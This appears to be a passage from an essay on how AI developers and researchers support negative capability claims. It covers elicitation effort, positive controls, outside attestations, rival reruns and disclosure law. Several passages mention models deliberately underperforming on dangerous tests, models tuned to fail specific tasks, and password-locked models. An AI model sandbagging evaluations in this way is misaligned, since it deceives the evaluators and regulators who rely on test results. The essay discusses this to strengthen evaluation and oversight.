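Academic researchers who test commercial models have fewer reasons for secrecy, yet they often omit the same details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education. A keyword search produced 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 qualified. An AI model recorded which models and settings the researchers had used, working from each abstract and, for the 4,766 papers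 with a readable copy available, the full text. Gringras and Salahshoor checked its results against their own coding of a sample.

Among 524 full-text papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 111 (21.2%) stated whether this reasoning was on or off. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to tools. Papers described the prompting strategy more often (71.9%). Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. Among papers from 2026, the share was 3%.

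Even papers in leading journals can omit elicitation details. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in highly ranked medical journals. Nearly all (96.9%) named the model version, but only about half printed the exact prompt, and only 6.3% stated whether the model had access to the web.

Researchers also draw conclusions much broader than their tests. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of an abstract doing this have risen by about 23% a year. A researcher might test GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt and no tools, for example, then write that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. That conclusion includes every other model and every method the researcher didn't try on GPT-4o mini.

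The tested models are often old, too. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model in each paper with the best model available at the time of testing, using an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, which is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most papers gave no test date, so this figure assumes testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model covered by the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Both figures show a lag, but its size is uncertain because so many papers omit the test date.

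Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, even though older models are more likely to fail. Papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. This null result is informative because it makes an additional lag of even a quarter of a point unlikely, when the typical lag is around ten points. A simpler calculation, which did not adjust for differences between journals, put the negative papers 0.77 points closer.

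The comparison is about which models the researchers chose, so it doesn't show whether negative papers disclose less about elicitation than positive ones. Even if both disclose equally little, the omissions weaken the negative papers' conclusions more.

### What silence means

When disclosure is free and sellers can prove what they say, buyers should assume that a seller who discloses nothing has the worst product, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981. Suppose that used cars have scores from 0 to 100, all equally common, and that each point is worth $100. Sellers know their own car's score and can prove it with a free certificate. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would pay $5,000, the average value. Sellers of cars above 50 would then show theirs, which would lower the average score of the remaining cars to 25, so sellers of cars above 25 would show theirs too. This would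 continue until only the worst cars were sold without a certificate.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure changes this. If showing a certificate costs $3,000, a seller with a score of 60 would receive $6,000 and keep $3,000, the same as for staying silent, because cars with scores from 0 to 60 are worth $3,000 on average. Only sellers with higher scores pay for the certificate, so the silent sellers now include many with decent cars. Ronald Dye found in 1985 that silence is also a weaker sign of a bad car if some sellers might have nothing to disclose. If half of them have never had their car inspected, and certificates are free again, a silent seller's car is worth about $4,100 on average, not far below the $5,000 average for all cars.

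By analogy, the score could stand for a test's sensitivity, and the certificate for a published elicitation method. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a capability, and then learns only that the model failed the test, would lower that estimate to 18% if silence about the method carried no information. If publishing were free and developers knew how sensitive their tests were, silence would indicate a worthless test, and the reader should stay at 30%. If publishing had a cost like that of the $3,000 certificate, the average test with an unpublished method would have a sensitivity of 0.3, and the reader should lower the estimate to 23%. If publishing were free but half the developers did not know how sensitive their test was, the reader should lower it to 20%.

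These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. Even an expert can't tell from a published prompt how sensitive a test is. Few customers choose a model based on how well its developer elicited dangerous capabilities, so the developer loses little by not disclosing its methods. Dye's case fits particularly well, though, because developers often don't know how much ability their methods failed to elicit.

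The analogy also suggests judging each omission separately. A jailbreak prompt or a set of fine-tuning examples would be risky to publish, so its absence is little evidence about the quality of the test. A missing token budget looks more suspicious because publishing one carries almost no risk. But *Frontier Lag* found that nearly four in five papers on reasoning models left out whether reasoning was on, which takes a few words to report and endangers nobody. Most of those researchers probably didn't think to mention it, so a missing token budget may also be an oversight.

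An omission is more significant when the developer usually reports the missing information. If a developer gives token budgets for nine tests but not the tenth, forgetfulness is a less convincing explanation than if it never gives any. Similarly, Anthropic included a warning about the saturated biology questions for one model but left it out for the next. It may have had a good reason, but readers were entitled to ask for it.

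Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August risk report moderately reassuring overall, on the presumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". The presumption is reasonable, because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The Next Web reported one such disclosure, that the company's filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. A company that volunteers facts like these is less likely to be hiding other embarrassing ones. But the presumption concerns only the company's candour, and a candid company can still have used a poor scaffold without knowing it.

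## How to support a negative claim without publishing the method

Readers can judge a test without being able to repeat it, but they need to know how sensitive it is. A developer can provide a lot of evidence about its sensitivity without revealing anything hazardous.

### Effort without the recipe

A developer can start by describing how much work the testers did and what kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a sample description for an invented model. Six researchers worked full-time for eight weeks, outside specialists spent 120 hours on adversarial prompts, and scientists gave 40 hours of advice. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, twice its normal limit, and take 120 seconds instead of 30. A reader could compare this team with the threat actor in the claim. STREAM's drafters wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

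A report can describe the fine-tuning data with a phrase such as "4,000 worked problems in harmless molecular biology", which lets readers check that the training was relevant to the test without revealing any of the problems.

Developers should report the hours spent on each test and the skills of the people who worked on it, because accurate totals can still mislead. In one sample from the STREAM standard, six people worked for eight weeks, or about 1,900 hours, but that time covers all the tests the company ran itself. If there were twelve tests, each got about 160 hours, which is a month's work for one person. Another sample describes a team that spent six weeks finding ways around a model's safeguards, but the total was only 240 hours, equivalent to one person working full time for those six weeks. Developers should also give specific amounts, such as token budgets. The Future of Life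 Institute's comparison of developers' disclosures noted "flexible token constraints" in some cyber tests, a phrase that leaves the size of the budget unclear.

The gain from each round of elicitation is better evidence of whether the testers had good ideas than the number of hours they spent. Suppose two teams each spend 400 hours on four rounds. Team A's scores are 20%, 35%, 41% and 42%, while Team B's are 20%, 27%, 34% and 42%. The final scores are the same, but Team B was still gaining about seven points a round when it stopped, so its score is probably further below what the model can do.

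Team A may have stopped because it ran out of ideas, and a score that plateaus under one scaffold can still rise under another. Readers could judge this more easily if the team named the kind of change it made in each round, including the changes that didn't help, and explained why it stopped.

METR's elicitation guidelines suggest other checks that a developer could publish safely. Success rates should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If a model often fails easy tasks, poor elicitation may be the cause. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task might mean the software sometimes crashes or the instructions are ambiguous. Testers may exclude or repeat runs that failed because of a fault, but these corrections should not lower the total score. If they lower it significantly, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming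 the test.

Developers can publish even hazardous test questions in redacted form. STREAM shows a question about modifying a pathogen, with the dangerous parts blacked out. A reader can see that a good answer contains four protocol steps totalling about 600 words, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. These details are enough to distinguish a demanding test from a quiz, although the reader has to trust the developer's account of how typical the question is.

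### Positive controls

A home pregnancy test has a control line that appears whether or not the user is pregnant. If the line is missing, the user can't trust a negative result. Testers of AI models can run a similar check by trying their procedure in a case where they already know the ability is present.

METR recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model (it suggested GPT-4 in 2024) and checking that the score is about what one would expect. It also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model. Testers could also try it on a harmless task of similar difficulty that someone else has already got the same model to do. For example, if they are testing for the ability to work with a dangerous virus, they might use a problem with baker's yeast.

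The developer can then publish the detection rate. If the procedure finds 18 of 20 known abilities, the estimated rate is 90%. As in the earlier example, a failure to find the dangerous capability would then lower a reader's belief that the model has it from 30% to 4%. But with only 20 known abilities tested, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. At 68%, the reader's belief would fall only to 12%. Even finding five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

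The larger problem is that the detection rate for control abilities may not apply to the capability in the claim. Testers know that a control ability is present because someone has already elicited it or deliberately put it there. An ability that nobody knows how to elicit cannot serve as a control, yet it is the kind that the test is most likely to miss. The detection rate will therefore tend to overstate the test's sensitivity.

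An elicitation method that works on one task may fail on another. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting worked on multiple-choice questions but failed with some models on a coding task. Refusals or suppressed knowledge may also limit a model on a dangerous task but not on a harmless one. If a model deliberately underperformed only on dangerous tasks, testers could detect its harmless abilities and still miss the dangerous ones.

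A reader can roughly allow for the possibility that the test's sensitivity of 0.9 doesn't transfer. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that it does, and that the sensitivity is otherwise only 0.3. The average sensitivity is then 0.72, and if the test fails to elicit the capability, the reader should put the probability that the model has it at 11% instead of 4%.

Controls are more informative if they include models that lack the ability and testers aren't told which models have it. Testers who know that an ability is present may keep trying until they find it, whereas on the real test they would have given up. The models without the ability also let testers measure false positives, such as cases where fine-tuning teaches a model the skill it was supposed to reveal. The developer should promise beforehand to publish the results, because otherwise it could quietly drop a control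 that went badly. Readers need to see bad results, because if a procedure misses 12 of 20 abilities known to be present, its failure to find a dangerous one is weak evidence.

### Giving the details to an outside party

Under STREAM's rule, a developer may leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing credit if the report states that it shared those specific details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation about them. The rule applies to elicitation when the developer cannot show how rigorous its work was without revealing something sensitive. It also covers hazards that the standard's drafters did not foresee.

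Suppose an institute writes only, "We reviewed the elicitation methods and found them appropriate." A reader learns only that someone outside the company saw some information about the methods. The institute may have spent an afternoon reading a summary or a month running the model. "Appropriate" could mean that the testers would elicit capabilities as well as an intelligence agency or that they had made no obvious mistakes.

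A more useful attestation would specify what the reviewers saw, what they asked for but did not get, how long they spent, and whether they ran the model themselves. It would also identify the threat actor they had in mind and include their judgment of whether the developer's testers had put in at least as much effort as that actor would. If the reviewers tried to improve the score, they could report how far it rose without explaining how they did it.

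Readers also need to know roughly how often the reviewer rejects tests. Suppose a reader thinks a test is equally likely to be strong, with a sensitivity of 0.9, or weak, with a sensitivity of 0.3, and again starts with a 30% belief that the model has the capability. If the model fails the test, that belief falls to 15%. Approval from a strict reviewer, who approves 90% of strong tests and 20% of weak ones, lowers it further to 8%. Approval from a lenient reviewer, who approves 90% of strong tests and 70% of weak ones, lowers it only to 13%, and approval from a reviewer who approves every test leaves it at 15%.

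Under METR's guidelines, a reviewer reads the records of the test runs, confirms that every failed run has a summary of what went wrong, and checks whether the testers handled each kind of failure properly. A reasoning error should count against the model only if the testers had tried to fix that kind of error during development, had already dealt with the five biggest causes of failure, or had not seen it before the final test. An attestation could report that the reviewer read 200 failed runs and disagreed with the testers about nine. That would be much more useful to readers than the word "appropriate", and it would reveal nothing about the task.

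Outside reviewers need access to the records, and may need the model itself to find out whether a different approach works. They also need to finish early enough for the developer to act on their findings before release. STREAM asks developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment. A similar figure for the outside review would show whether the reviewers could have changed anything.

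Independence is harder to arrange. A reviewer that depends on a company for fees or access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism. If the company can also veto publication, as OpenAI could when METR reviewed its study of gpt-oss, readers can't be sure they would have heard about a serious disagreement. A contract could instead let the company remove only hazardous or confidential details and require it to mark each removal. STREAM also calls for reporting notable disagreements about the results, and an attestation would be a sensible place to record them.

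### Letting another team try to beat the result

A reviewer might read the whole method and still not think of a better one, so METR proposes that testers make two declarations and that others check them later. First, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning that they do not expect another team to do significantly better on the same test. Second, they declare that their safety margin is large enough that their projections of the model's capabilities, which allow for more elicitation, scale and time, will not be significant underestimates.

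Another team checks the declaration about elicitation by trying to improve the score significantly. The developer can publish how much the score rose, who the team was and how much time it had, while both teams keep their methods secret. Project Zero could rerun Meta's exploitation tests because Meta had published them. For a hazardous test, the developer would have to arrange the rerun and supply the materials under a confidentiality agreement.

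The second team should first work without seeing the original method. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding a method that brings out the capability if the model has it. A reader who initially sees a 30% chance that the model has the capability should lower that to about 15% after one team fails. If the second team's chances are independent of the first's, its failure lowers the figure to about 6%. But if the second team starts with the first team's scaffold, it may make the same mistakes, so its failure is much weaker evidence. After trying its own approach, the second team can also try to improve the original method.

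The new team should also have some fresh tasks. METR points out that outsiders may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while leaving most of its underlying ability intact. Such a model might do much better on new tasks of the same kind.

A rerun by a rival team can still be misleading if the rival has only a week and the original team had three months, or if the rival has little to gain from embarrassing the developer. Paying the rival a bonus for every point it adds to the score would give it more reason to try. Its budget should match that of the threat actor in the claim, because a success that requires $2 million doesn't refute a claim about amateurs with $15,000.

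The declaration about the safety margin takes longer to check. The developer has to predict a number, such as a score of no more than 45% by the end of next year, so that others can compare it with the scores people get from the model. If someone reaches 60% within the stated budget, the margin was too small. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its withheld files on the day of the claim, so that an auditor who saw the files later could confirm that nobody had changed them.

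Over several years, these checks would give developers a track record. If a company had made 20 negative claims and rivals had overturned three, readers would have a rough basis for judging the next one. They would also need to know how many of the other 17 claims anyone had seriously tried to overturn, because untested claims are not evidence that the company's testing is reliable.

METR had not run a full evaluation using this method when it published its guidelines. The reasoning behind the rerun does not depend on how METR classifies failures, but a developer's signature alone does not make the two declarations reliable.

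### What developers must tell regulators

A developer could do all this voluntarily, but current laws require only some of it. In Europe, companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which describes how they manage risk, within five business days of confirming it. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they must also give the office a report on each model before putting it on the market, explaining how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks. EU confidentiality rules cover what they send.

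The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation for the full assessment before release. Companies must also run lighter tests at other points in a model's life, but these are exempt from the appendix that contains the requirement. Their results help determine whether the company investigates further, so a weak test could prevent a fuller one. As a partial check, the Commission can request information and access to models from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

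California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with very similar wording. California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to summarise publicly its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The law does not specifically require the developer to publish token budgets, staff hours or any other measure of elicitation.

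Developers may redact these documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. This is a good rule, but it applies only to text that a developer wrote and then removed. It doesn't require a company that never put its token budget in the document to explain the omission.

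California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Officials might learn from them about a danger that the public report leaves out, but the summaries don't have to include the elicitation methods used in the assessment either.

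The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called one afternoon of prompting "extensive" might violate it, but one that sincerely and reasonably overestimated how good its scaffold was probably would not, even though its negative claim could be just as wrong.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rules on public summaries, redactions and misleading statements. The internal-use summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York's law adds a useful provision that lets the new office consider further reporting or publication requirements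 if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask for token budgets and hours of elicitation without a new law.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on July 6, 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's bill at one stage included audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

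The audits begin in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, as a good attestation would.

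The auditor only decides whether the developer has substantially followed the law, including its duty to comply with its own safety framework. If the developer has committed in that framework to matching the effort of a named threat actor, the auditor has something definite to check. But if it has committed only to "appropriate testing", it could pass the audit with a test that would miss the dangerous capability in most models that have it. State officials may not see much more than the public does, because the law lets developers redact the copy that officials receive on request.

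The federal government has disclosed far less about its own review of AI models. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knows what is in the federal framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had requested the records and sued for them. The government sent 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance redacted. The group planned to continue its lawsuit.

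Parts of such a framework may need to stay secret, for instance if they describe how to get weapons information out of a model. The criteria and the minimum effort for a test probably do not need the same protection. If officials clear a model under undisclosed rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials tested for a given capability or how hard they tried to find it, so they learn little more than that the model was approved.

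### A negative claim rewritten

Suppose a company publishes this claim about an invented model:

> Our experts tested Model K extensively and found that it cannot give meaningful help with dangerous laboratory work.

The company could support the claim without revealing any hazardous detail, as in this version, in which all the facts and figures are also invented:

> We tested whether Model K could help three people with undergraduate training in biology, $15,000 and six months to solve problems in dangerous laboratory work. We assumed that they would use our public service and get round its refusals. Before testing, we registered with a government institute that a score below 50%, the average for biology undergraduates, would count as strong evidence that the model could not give this help, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. Four software engineers and four biologists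 with doctorates worked only on this test for ten weeks, or about 3,200 hours, using a version of the model that refused two of the 400 questions. It scored 31% with plain prompts, 38% with better prompts and a literature search, 42% after we also fine-tuned it on 4,000 harmless laboratory problems, and 43% with five times as many tokens. To check the procedure, colleagues hid a harmless laboratory skill in 20 copies of the model and mixed them with ten weaker models that lacked it. The testers, who did not know which were which, found the skill in 17 of the 20 copies and in none of the weaker models. The institute spent four weeks reviewing our prompts, our training data and 150 failed answers that it chose itself, and judged our effort at least equal to what the three people could manage. We could edit its statement only to remove hazardous details. A testing company then reached 38% without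 seeing our method and 44% after seeing it, the highest score so far (95% confidence interval 39% to 49%). We know of no easy way to raise this score substantially, and we expect it to stay below 50% until June 30, 2027. We will repeat the test every three months and publish the results. We have withheld the questions, prompts and training examples to prevent misuse, and the scaffold for commercial reasons.

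The 50% threshold follows an example in STREAM, where a developer registers in advance that scoring below the human novice average would rule out a more advanced ability. That inference makes sense only if the test is easier than the real task, so the company has to defend that assumption. The institute, which has seen the questions, could state whether it agrees.

A reader who initially saw a 30% chance that Model K could give this help would have lowered it to 18% after reading the bare claim, if they considered every sensitivity equally likely. The controls in the longer version suggest a sensitivity of 85%, which would lower the chance to 6%. With a sensitivity of 62%, the bottom of the confidence interval for the controls, the chance would be 14%. A reader who doubts that a harmless skill is a good stand-in for a dangerous one might choose a figure closer to 14%.

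The longer version also lets a reader accept every figure in the claim and still disagree with the company, arguing that it should prepare stronger safeguards now. The best score is only six points below the threshold, and the round that added better prompts and a literature search raised the score by seven. Another gain of that size before June would put the model above the threshold.
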